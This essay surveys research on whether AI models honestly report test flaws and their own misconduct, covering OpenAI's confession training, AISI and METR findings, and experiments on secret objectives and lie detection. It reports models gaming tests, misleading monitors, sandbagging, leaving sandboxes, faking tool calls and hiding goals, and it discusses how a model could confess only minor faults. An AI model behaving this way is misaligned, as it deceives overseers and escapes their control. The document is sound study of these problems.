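GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory assertions, and o3 on 49%. The researchers then told the models that if they found an error in a task, they should submit a particular string to end the run and request human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Before the researchers added the string, their instructions already told models to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half the tasks. On a different set of problems, from LiveCodeBench, changing only the wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% with the loosest version to 1% with the strictest. Strict instructions may therefore reduce cheating far less in a large software project than on short programming problems, though giving models a specific way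 to report flaws seems to help in large projects.

Some of the improvement may come from ending the run, since a model that sends the string has no further chance to cheat. The models could normally submit again after failing the tests, and repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

Developers can learn from the string only that the model thinks something is wrong, so they would have to find the fault themselves. The researchers already knew the faults because they had planted every contradiction. Their results are good evidence that giving a model an approved way to stop reduces cheating, but do not show whether a model can report a fault that its developers have missed.

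When models cheated, their explanations could mislead a reviewer. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names, but an altered test still expected the old ones. The model wrote code that passed the test and said the code preserved backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the model had made up the justification or had misunderstood the task.

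### What models admit after cheating

In July 2026, AISI studied a harder kind of disclosure by asking models about things they had already done. In its tests, a model must break into simulated systems to find a hidden sequence of characters. Hacking is allowed only within set limits, and AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside them or takes a prohibited action.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI gave each of five models 475 runs, and all five cheated in some of them. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 in between. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that were not the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used a model to review the full record of each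 run, and it treats the rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

When asked about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, and even those that acknowledged it often said it was allowed. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone.

The written reasoning did not always show whether a model knew it was breaking the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that the monitor flagged, because it decides how much to write at each step. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A developer reading that transcript would know that the model had recognised the problem, even if its later answer did not reveal this.

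These results look much worse than the 153 correct reports out of 154, but the models were in very different positions. Gomez's models could report a fault in someone else's grader before they had done anything wrong, and their instructions encouraged them to do so. AISI's models had already broken a rule when they were asked. The same model could well be accurate in one situation and evasive in the other, so a good record of reporting flaws shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model admits misconduct. With confessions, OpenAI is trying to train models to do better in the second situation.

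An older experiment found even less openness, although nobody asked the model to report anything. In a study published in April 2025, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a long argument that the wrong answer was correct. Before this training, when Anthropic added hints to questions, the model had mentioned the ones it used 25% of the time.

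The questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and Anthropic thought it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on more demanding tasks. The newer models in Gomez's experiment wrote about faulty tests in 44% of runs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because noticing that a test is wrong is different from admitting to having exploited it, but Gomez's result is a reason not to assume that the 2025 figure describes current models.

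### How other flaws came to light

GPT-5's part in building *EvilGenie* comes closer to a discovery than any of the reports Gomez collected. As far as Gabor and colleagues report, it was the first to identify seven of the faulty problems, and Gomez later catalogued a confirmed fault in each. But Gabor's team had asked GPT-5 to review the problems, not solve them, so it had no score at stake and no conduct of its own to report. The result is evidence that a model can find real flaws when asked, which is useful to developers but reveals little about its honesty.

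Gomez found another unknown error without any model mentioning it. Claude Fable 5 had written her checks for correct solutions and was also one of the models in the experiment, so she had an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, write its own checks from the problem statements. The two sets disagreed about 24 runs. Ten of these disagreements came from an outdated results file, which still contained verdicts from an earlier, faulty version of one check. When Gomez rebuilt the file, five of the ten runs changed from unsolved to solved. She found the error by comparing the two sets of checks, so she did not need to believe anything either model said about itself.

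Flaws also come to light when a model exploits them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every visible and hidden test on three of Gabor and colleagues' problems with shortcuts that did not solve the general case, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. In 2026, automated monitors reviewed recent transcripts from Anthropic's own evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had compromised outside systems. Anthropic now advises outside evaluators to have a model try to break out of a sandbox before testing begins, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Such a report could reveal a flaw that nobody knew about, though again the model would be reporting it only because someone had asked it to.

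Models can also game rewards for candour. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It also piled on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Some of those caveats may well have been true, but when a model adds caveats because they are rewarded, they don't show its developers which ones matter.

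The most serious recent case of models failing to report flaws occurred at OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and according to Gomez's summary of the published investigations, the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. OpenAI later concluded that its monitors, which were not running on those evaluations, would have flagged the activity more than a day before the breach.

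A report might have helped even after the attack had started. Some agents already had the correct answer but kept going for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As Gomez argues, a person who read a report stating that belief could have corrected it.

The agents may not have been hiding the flaw. OpenAI's review lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes, and agents with no accepted way to stop may keep looking for another route. But a missing exit does not explain everything. METR's investigators, whose findings Gomez also summarises, estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained deliberately faked tool calls, and that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Because a model would also use a tool call to report a flaw, developers would need a record that the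 agents could not alter before they could rely on such reports. OpenAI now proposes to reward agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

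## The view that a verified disclosure is evidence of honesty

A model that knows about the exit line can score 1 on the date task whenever the task comes up. If it reports the line, the developers repair the grader, and the model then has to get the leap years right. Nobody else has noticed the flaw, so the model could safely stay silent. People tend to believe a witness whose testimony damages the witness's own case, and the same reasoning supports treating the model's report as evidence of honesty.

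A general disposition to tell the truth would be a simple explanation for the report. It would also apply to the rest of the model's account, including its claim that it only wanted the point. Anyone who accepts the confirmed claims but doubts this one must assume that the model is truthful about graders but not about itself, and should be able to explain why training would have produced that difference. Training can instil broad traits, at least in some cases. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the training domains.

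How much the model gave up by reporting depends on its instructions and rewards. With Dearnaley's bonus, the model would lose nothing in that attempt by reporting. Gomez's models had instructions to report. The argument for honesty is much stronger when nobody requested or rewarded the report.

A model doesn't normally remember its earlier training attempts, and developers repair a reported flaw only after the current attempt is over. The model therefore loses something by reporting the flaw only if it cares about its score in later attempts as well as the current one. For this reason, an unprompted report is mainly evidence that the model isn't protecting a source of future reward.

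### How OpenAI trains models to confess

Developers can also try to train a model to be honest and then test how far that honesty generalizes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After the model gives its main answer, it receives a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) requesting a confession.

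In the confession, the model lists everything its answer should have achieved, including requirements the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer met each one, gives reasons, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores how complete the list of requirements is, how accurate the assessments are and whether any uncertainties are missing.

This score trains only the confession. On the date task, a model that used the exit line would keep its point for passing. It could also earn the confession reward by writing that it never fixed the function and citing the line that ended the tests. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves and keep the proceeds.

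One argument for this view is that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. On a hard coding problem, a genuine attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack might have a 50% chance of fooling the grader. If a pass is worth 1 point, the genuine attempt averages 0.1 points and the hack 0.5, so training favours the hack.

The expected rewards are different for the confession. Suppose a false denial would also fool its judge half the time, and so earn 0.5 on average. An honest confession only requires the model to show what it did, not to solve the hard problem. If the judge can verify honest confessions 90% of the time, they earn 0.9 on average. Honesty is the better policy whenever that verification rate is above 50%, even though the judge is still easy to fool.

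Barak and colleagues expect the rate to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can produce the evidence, and because a judge can check one stated fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults. More blatant cheating should be easier to prove. On the date task, the judge would only have to look at the top line of the file.

The judge also doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule. OpenAI points out that if developers knew that, they could penalise the violation directly. Without that requirement, confession training can run in ordinary environments as well as in ones built to tempt the model into breaking rules. This should make it harder for a model to learn to confess only when a task looks like a safety test.

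OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were unlike its training tasks and were designed to provoke hacking, invented facts, violated instructions and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for example, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess to about one violation in five. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

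### Confessing to a judge that cannot count

In one experiment, OpenAI tested the reward argument with a deliberately weak judge that scored both the main answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and during training the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its actual length. The judge often accepted the label.

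As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits, but the confessions improved until the model admitted almost every time that it had missed the counts. This is the result to expect if the argument is right, because a false confession is rewarded only if the judge keeps believing the labels. When the model confesses truthfully, it can point the judge to a particular sentence and its real length.

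The experiment resembles the discovery of an unknown flaw in one respect, because the judge had often missed the problem until the confession pointed it out. But the researchers knew that the judge was weak, and a word count is very easy to check.

OpenAI's published example also shows that a confession may reveal little about motive. While working on the letter, the model reasoned that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. In its confession, as OpenAI paraphrases it, the model mentions the labels and admits that the counts are wrong, but describes the answer as a failed attempt. OpenAI calls the labels a way to trick the grader. The model doesn't confess to that, and it may have just written down the numbers it was aiming for.

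### What training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. A separate judge model, given the bad behaviour each test targeted, sorted the confessions into five groups: those that said the behaviour had made the answer fail a specific requirement, mentioned it only elsewhere, were unsure whether it had happened, didn't discuss it, or denied it.

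Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model was already mostly correct in denying misconduct or not mentioning it. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version more often named a requirement it had failed and less often said it was unsure.

After training, the results appeared to get worse on one test because fewer confessions counted as full admissions. The test looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In it, the model is told that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a possible reason to answer incorrectly. The researchers read the failures and found that in most of them the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold. They consider these cases borderline, but the missing reason matters more than the admission to anyone who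 wants to know what a model is trying to achieve.

On a forum copy of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, a commenter questioned them about this result. Experiments that varied the scenario had already shown that the consequences for deployment drove the behaviour, although o3, at least, considered innocent-sounding explanations in its reasoning. Researchers therefore had independent evidence about the motive, which is rare, and the training seemed to have made the model less likely to state that motive. The commenter worried that confession training might work well for reward hacking while making other kinds of misalignment harder to see.

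Barak agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. He said researchers usually need an intervention to establish the reason, such as running the same prompt without the deployment rule. He also suggested the result might depend on whether the test defines sandbagging as giving wrong answers or as giving them in order to avoid the threshold. The looser definition would count many of the misses as successes, but the confessions would still lack the reason. He said the team planned to investigate further before deploying confessions.

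Barak and colleagues also gave a monitoring model either the confession or the original reasoning and measured how well it could detect various properties of the confessing model's behaviour, often whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession, though in some it did better. The researchers note that a confession covers wrongdoing, and being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily wrongdoing.

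### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether the training had made the model more honest. The untrained model already confessed fairly well. OpenAI had examined the trained model's mistaken confessions and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, then told Marks that the same analysis of the untrained model had found no deliberate omissions either. If the untrained model wasn't hiding anything, the training couldn't have made it hide less. Marks's best guess was that the trained model had become more thorough and generally better at writing confessions.

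Marks had also suspected at first that the model had just learned what its grader liked. He dropped this idea after Wu explained that the training judge scored the general accuracy of a confession, while the test judge checked whether it said the model had done one particular bad thing. Wu did acknowledge a subtler version of the problem, which is that the training judge seemed to score longer confessions higher, and these contain more sentences that another judge could count as an admission. On some tests, the trained model did confess slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

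Wu thought the word-count experiment was better evidence of honesty, because there the model had learned a real hack and so had something to hide. But OpenAI hadn't trained a control model on the same task, with the same weak judge and no reward for confessing, though it had trained a control of this kind for its main experiments. A control for the word-count experiment would show whether the honesty reward caused the improvement.

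The two sides disagreed about how the comparison would turn out. Wu expected confessions to be significantly less accurate without the honesty reward, and in another reply the OpenAI side predicted that their accuracy would stay flat. Marks expected accuracy not to fall and thought it might rise, partly because of unpublished experiments in which a model had learned to hack coding tasks. If he is right, models become better at recognising their hacks simply by learning them, and the honesty reward contributes little to the near-perfect confessions. The OpenAI researchers said they would consider running the comparison, but that it was technically cumbersome.

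Marks also wanted a test in which the untrained model lies in its confession, so that there would be some dishonesty to correct. Barak accepted that the existing tests were designed to produce bad behaviour in the main answer, not dishonest confessions. He was more interested in whether the method still worked with far more training.

Wu suggested that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That seems right for a report about a grader, since the developers get the same useful information whether the model is being honest or just thorough. It is less convincing for a model's account of its goals. A more thorough model will find more faults in its own work, but that is no reason to expect it to answer truthfully when the truth would disadvantage it.

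The researchers found no deliberate omissions, even before training, which gives the view some support. This suggests that models seldom lie outright when their developers ask for a full account in this form. But the researchers had to judge which omissions were deliberate without direct access to what the model knew. AISI's models were also much less forthcoming about cheating in cybersecurity tests, so the result may not hold in other situations.

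The form of a confession may also make admissions more likely, by giving the model a separate place for them. A small experiment suggests that a separate place is not enough without training. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, used 100 synthetic logs in which an agent had sent a broad data query and never received the results. Each log ended with a question that only those results could answer. When Rocchia asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether any results were missing, it answered yes for every log.

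He then had the model answer the question at the end of each log and attach a structured record, with a section for anything unresolved. Both the answer and the record mentioned the missing results for 30 logs, and neither did for the other 70. The record therefore added nothing about the missing results that wasn't already in the answer. By contrast, OpenAI says that its trained model sometimes admitted in confessions to bad behaviour it had hidden in the main answer.

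The difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to training. Rocchia's model wrote the record along with its answer, not afterwards in response to a separate request, and the log described actions that the model hadn't taken. His comparison of records and answers was also exploratory and relied on verdicts from a judge model. In another condition, he left out the record and added the sentence "Be honest in your response." The number of answers that omitted the gap fell from 73 to 9, although most answers still relied on the old data and only added a caveat.

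### When the judge does not know about the flaw

OpenAI's confessions mostly concern the model's own conduct, because the form covers whether the answer met its requirements, not whether the grader works. A model that used the exit line would have to reveal the flaw to explain its failure. A model that noticed the same flaw but repaired the function honestly would have met every requirement. It could mention the flaw under uncertainties, but no question would prompt it to. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might honestly answer every question its developers ask and still not reveal problems they didn't know to ask about.

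Even so, one commenter on the forum copy saw confessions as bug reports about the environments. Confessions would miss many of a model's faults, but developers could use them to fix the graders and tasks that had rewarded cheating. Those fixes might also remove some of the faults that the confessions had missed.

But the incentive to be honest is much weaker when the judge doesn't know about a flaw. The 50% argument assumes that a false or incomplete confession often fails. Another commenter on Barak and colleagues' post imagined a model that has tampered with its test so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model then succeeds 99.9% of the time if it stays silent and 95% of the time if it discloses, so it does best by admitting a few minor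 faults and leaving out the serious one.

The commenter proposed a bonus for the worst fault that a model accurately admits. If an ordinary successful confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a bonus of just over 0.05 would make disclosure the better choice in this example. If the judge understood only one explanation in five, the bonus would have to be about 4, which would also give the model an incentive to invent serious faults unless the judge almost always rejected the inventions.

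Barak replied that OpenAI was adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. But the penalty applies only when the judge detects the omission. At a detection rate of 0.1%, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the ordinary reward to make silence the worse choice. Barak also said that OpenAI was exploring ways to strengthen the judge, such as giving it more computing time than the model it judges. This looks more promising, because if the judge detected the tampering 10% of the time, silence would succeed in only 90% of cases, and disclosure would be the better choice even without a penalty.

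Barak argued that a model is safer confessing if it can't predict exactly what the judge will miss. He thought training could eventually make honesty a reflex, just as developers could train a model to always put an exclamation mark after the word "apple". A model with this reflex would report an unknown flaw even if silence would earn more reward, which is what this view requires. He conceded that a capable model might bypass the reflex by adding misleading material to its own context before it confesses, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

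Other commenters doubted that training would produce this reflex at all. Their objection comes from a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows and not just what its overseers would conclude. A model can earn the confession reward by reporting what happened or by predicting what a human reviewer would say after looking at the answer. When the reviewer is wrong, only the prediction earns the reward, so training could favour predicting the reviewer over reporting what happened.

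One participant was more optimistic because language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, probably including those who honestly report everything they have done. Training might only need to strengthen that pattern, which could then survive an occasional mistaken reward. The reply was that models cope well with random errors in their rewards but not with errors that all push in the same direction, as these mistaken rewards would.

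A verified disclosure of an undiscovered flaw is useful evidence in this dispute. Nobody had noticed the exit line, so a model that wrote only what its reviewers would have said about the attempt wouldn't have mentioned it. The exception is a model that had learned from public descriptions that developers like to hear about this kind of flaw. The confession experiments can't provide the same evidence, because the researchers had decided in advance which bad behaviour to look for in each test.

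### Gaming a reward for honesty

Models can also learn to satisfy an honesty reward without becoming more honest. Claude Mythos Preview did so by adding many caveats. Anthropic discarded the affected training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

Anthropic traced the model's notes to "the reviewer" back to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. The notes had spread to other tasks, so training had produced a general habit, as the view would predict, but the habit was to write for whoever might be scoring the work. To an observer, this could look much like candour.

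Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored honesty, or whether the reward applied to a separate output as in OpenAI's method, so the incident doesn't show that confessions have the same weakness. But any reward that punishes a missing caveat more reliably than a needless one will encourage extra caveats. OpenAI's confession reward depends on whether the model leaves out uncertainties and on whether its judgements are accurate. Scoring accuracy should discourage false admissions, but a judge would struggle to mark a vague warning such as "some edge cases may remain" as wrong.

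The same problem could affect reports of environment flaws. If a model lists 20 possible faults in every grader it sees, and each has a 5% chance of being real, it will name one real fault per grader on average. Developers who recorded only the confirmed faults would see many verified disclosures from a model that was guessing. They need to count the wrong guesses too, and to ask for a demonstration like Dearnaley's pair of files, which commits the model to one specific fault. No such demonstration exists for a motive, so the same model could end every report by saying that it only wanted to earn the point, and no rerun could prove it wrong.

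## The view that it shows only a habit of reporting what can be checked

Suppose the model's report on the date task has two sentences. One describes the exit line, and the other says that the model used it only because it wanted the point. The developers rerun the grader, find that the claim about the exit line is true, and give the reward for an accepted report. The training update makes the whole report more likely, including the sentence about motive, and would have done so even if that sentence had been false.

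Training could make a model truthful about graders but not about itself, because developers can reward truthfulness only where they can check it. Over thousands of reports, false claims about exit codes, missing files and edited tests lower the model's reward, so training makes them rarer. False claims about motive go unpenalized as long as they sound reasonable. The model could therefore learn to write whatever readers find plausible about its own aims, without any plan to deceive them.

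On this view, a verified disclosure is some evidence of honesty, but further ones soon add nothing. Suppose the developers start with a 30% chance that the model is honest about everything, a 30% chance that it is honest only about matters they can check, and a 40% chance that it never mentions flaws. A confirmed report rules out the last possibility, which raises the chance that the model is honest about everything from 30% to 50%. Further reports leave it at 50%, because a model that is honest only about checkable matters would make them too. To learn more, the developers need to check statements that the model doesn't expect them to check.

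### Admissions and denials

OpenAI's case for confessions relies on it being easier for a judge to check one stated fault than to search a whole answer for faults. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Barak and colleagues' post thought this was probably true today but would not be for long. The commenter worried that a model might do something wrong that people would struggle to notice, such as tampering with a measurement. When asked about it, the model would say what a person would have said after looking at whatever was easy to measure. That answer may be "this is fine", which is as hard to verify as the original work.

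On the date task, if the model says it quit before the tests ran, the developers only have to check one line. If it says it repaired the function properly, they have to test its leap-year arithmetic and search the file for anything that could have interfered with the grader. The commenter also described a model that presents a mostly harmless fault as the worst thing it did. The developers can easily confirm that fault, but to confirm that it did nothing worse, they have to search for other faults.

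A model's account of its goals consists largely of denials. A model that says "I only wanted the point" admits to one aim and, by saying "only", denies every other aim it might have had. Even if the developers could confirm that it wanted the point, they would still have to rule out the others.

The commenter did expect confession training to help for a while, most with flagrant hacks and least with tasks that have no clear standard of success. Another participant suggested that developers plant subtle ways to cheat. Because they would know about these in advance, they could reward honest reports of cheating they would otherwise have missed. This would extend training to behavior that is hard to check, but it works only if the honesty carries over to cases nobody planted.

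### Eliciting latent knowledge

The commenter was invoking the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give it a formal statement. They call a fact latent when the people asking about it can't observe it. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the answer that the model itself considers most probable. Training can't reward honesty directly, because developers can't observe what a model believes. If the evaluator gives feedback in good faith, the two relevant answers to a question about some unknown Y are:

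- Honest answer: the value y that maximises P(Y = y | what the model observes), according to the model's own beliefs.
- Rewarded answer: the value y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes).

Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. If every training label is right, the model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Both rules fit the training labels perfectly, and they differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues call a model that learns the second rule an evaluation simulator.

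They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, then any model that performs optimally in every situation must be an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about whether graders are sound, and the reviewers wrongly approve all 30 graders that trust the exit code. An honest and accurate model scores 970, while a model that predicts the reviewers scores 1,000.

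The other result applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The training method may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in any situation outside training and the method doesn't favor some equally capable models over others.

The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, but not how often training will produce a dishonest one. Real training may also favour some models over others that perform equally well, since it starts from a model that has already learned from much human writing. The proof assumes that the developers and the model understand each question in the same way, which is reasonable for an exit code but much less certain for a question about goals.

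Another commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues argued that varied training would make simulating the evaluator less effective, because the model would sometimes mispredict what the evaluator can see, a prediction an honest model doesn't need to make. This seems a good reason for developers to vary how they check reports about graders. Varying the checks helps less with reports about motives, because the model can safely predict that no evaluator can see them.

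A verified disclosure of an undiscovered flaw is evidence against the view that the model only repeats its reviewers' opinion, but not against every evaluation simulator. The reward for the report on the date task depended on what the reviewers concluded after rerunning the grader. A model could learn to predict the result of every check its developers can run, and it would then report the exit line. When the developers asked about its motive, it would give a modest answer because it would predict that no check could contradict one.

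### Questions that nobody asks

A model can also answer every question truthfully and still leave out something important, as Barak and colleagues concede. They attribute this to the rigid structure of a confession, and they think a model's written reasoning could reveal such problems because it has no fixed format.

Suppose the developers of the date task give the model a list of 12 known kinds of flaw, including readable answer files and solutions left in git history, and ask about each one. If the list leaves out exit codes, the model can answer all 12 questions correctly and earn full marks while using the exit line. No lie detector would catch this, because nothing the model said was false. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog acknowledge that a lie detector tests only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

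The developers could finish by asking the model whether anything else is wrong. They can check any fault it then names, but if it answers "nothing else", that is another denial, which they can check only by searching the whole environment themselves.

A report of an undiscovered flaw shows that the model sometimes volunteers things nobody knew to ask about. This is better evidence than any number of correct answers to a checklist of known flaws. But the report is still about graders, and the model may be less forthcoming about itself. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, most of the confessions that weren't full admissions mentioned the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

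### From school questions to secret objectives

For these reasons, honesty about checkable matters might not carry over to goals. Researchers have tested whether it does by training models to be honest about one thing and then asking them about another.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, a user asks a school-level factual question and the model gives either the right answer or a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The training covered both replies, so the model learned to give wrong answers about half the time and to admit to them.

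The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book visitors' flights only on American Airlines, however expensive the tickets were. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it acted as a tutor and either tried to get the user's email address or gave the user a suspicious link. None of the 770 conversations involved objectives or secrets.

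After each task, the researchers asked the model to say either that it had hidden goals or that it did not. The untrained model always denied having any. The trained model's answers scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted to with the share of its admissions that were correct. When it had no hidden goal, it claimed one at most 1% of the time.

Identifying the objective was harder. The researchers divided each objective into three details and repeated the questioning ten times for every transcript. They counted a detail only if it came up in at least half the repetitions. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning made no difference on three of the four tasks.

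The wording and order of the questions also mattered. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked best, while starting with open questions led to more denials and refusals. The trained model disclosed the least when the researchers asked whether it was doing anything harmful. They suspect earlier training had made models less likely to describe their behavior as harmful, although some of the objectives were not clearly harmful.

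This is the clearest evidence against the view in its strict form, because training on school questions did change what the model said about its objectives. But the objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it could answer by repeating them. Li and colleagues found that the trained model reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded. When they asked it about transcripts produced by the untrained model, it still detected most of the secret objectives, though it revealed fewer details and the cover stories now misled it. It had no memory of doing those tasks, so much of what it reported must have come from the text.

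The model had been told to keep the secret, so some of the improvement may also have come from disobedience. In a separate test, the model followed its system instructions over a user's conflicting requests 72% of the time before the training and 61% after. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause. The training also did not make the model less likely to carry out the secret objectives.

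### Which wrong answers a model has to admit

Li and colleagues also trained a version of the model only on the admissions. The same wrong answers were in the conversation, but the model did not learn to produce them. It then detected far fewer secret objectives on two of the tasks and revealed no details on any of them. Before this result was published, Marks had cited it to argue that honesty training works only if it corrects some existing dishonesty.

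A further test supports his explanation. GPT-4.1 already answered the follow-up question correctly 99% of the time, so training on admissions alone could barely improve it. After Li and colleagues trained it only to give wrong answers, that figure fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This training had made the model less honest about its false answers, which left room for training on admissions to improve its honesty.

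They then tested whether the transfer depended on admissions matching the truth or matching what the model believed. They used questions so hard that GPT-4.1 got them wrong every time, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to call those answers false, which was correct, and another to call them true, which the model presumably believed. Most of the transfer disappeared in the first version, and much of it returned in the second.

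This is awkward for any scheme that rewards verified reports, because rerunning the grader tests whether a report is true, not whether the model believed it. Penalising a model for sincerely reporting a flaw that turns out not to exist punishes an honest statement. Dearnaley's gentler treatment of occasional mistakes may therefore matter for honesty as well as for encouraging models to keep reporting.

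The original method has the unwanted effect of teaching a model to get facts wrong. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to remove this effect by training GPT-4.1 on its own natural mistakes. To find these, they asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. They trained another version on the same questions with a wrong answer the model had never chosen.

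| Training | Wrong answers | Transfer to secret objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, full method | Supplied, and the model learned to give them | Strong |
| Li and colleagues, admissions only | Supplied, but the model did not learn to give them | Much weaker |
| Chaurasia and colleagues, supplied errors | Answers the model had never chosen | Strong |
| Chaurasia and colleagues, natural errors | The model's own mistakes | Much weaker |

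Training on natural mistakes protected the model's accuracy. On factual questions that the untrained model could answer, the version trained on natural mistakes was wrong 11% of the time, compared with 48% for the version trained on supplied errors. But its honesty carried over much less well. In one test, the researchers told each model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake in it, then asked whether the answer was true. The version trained on supplied errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was only 5 points for the version trained on natural mistakes, no better than for the untrained model.

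Chaurasia and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that a model believes its own mistakes and so isn't confessing to anything when it learns to call them false. They compared mistakes the model made only occasionally with mistakes it made most of the time, and the two kinds transferred equally badly. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the model still sometimes gives even an occasional mistake as its answer. They also checked whether the model had learned only to reject its own answers, and found that it rejected other wrong answers just as often as the version trained on supplied errors did. The difference remains unexplained, and they tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run for each version.

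If these results hold for reports about environments, what the model did before reporting should matter. A model that knowingly uses the exit line and then admits to it is doing something close to what Li and colleagues trained, which was to say something false and then admit it. A model that reports a faulty grader without exploiting it has nothing to admit, so rewarding such reports would be more like training on admissions alone, and could make models better at reporting flaws without making them more honest in general. Nearly all the reports in Gomez's experiment were like this. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the most common disclosures are the least likely to teach honesty that carries over to goals.

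### A goal that training had put there

A goal that a model has acquired in training is a harder test, because the model can't just repeat its instructions. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) includes such a goal in one of five settings where Claude models said things they apparently knew to be false. The researchers didn't let any honesty method use examples from those settings, reasoning that honesty matters most where nobody can check it, as with a model's private knowledge of its own goals.

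Two of the settings used the released version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 without further training. In one, the model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to want the information for harm, but answered the same questions correctly otherwise. For the remaining three settings, Anthropic researchers had trained models to lie or hide something. One such model had learned to follow secret instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. Another did worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

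The model with a trained-in goal was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. This gave it a more general tendency to seek high scores from reward models.

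Wang and colleagues trained each model on confessions in which it admits either that its instructions tell it to do harm or that it has just lied. Across the five settings, average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further to 65%. Comparison training on code, ordinary instructions and web text did much less, so the models weren't simply forgetting how to lie.

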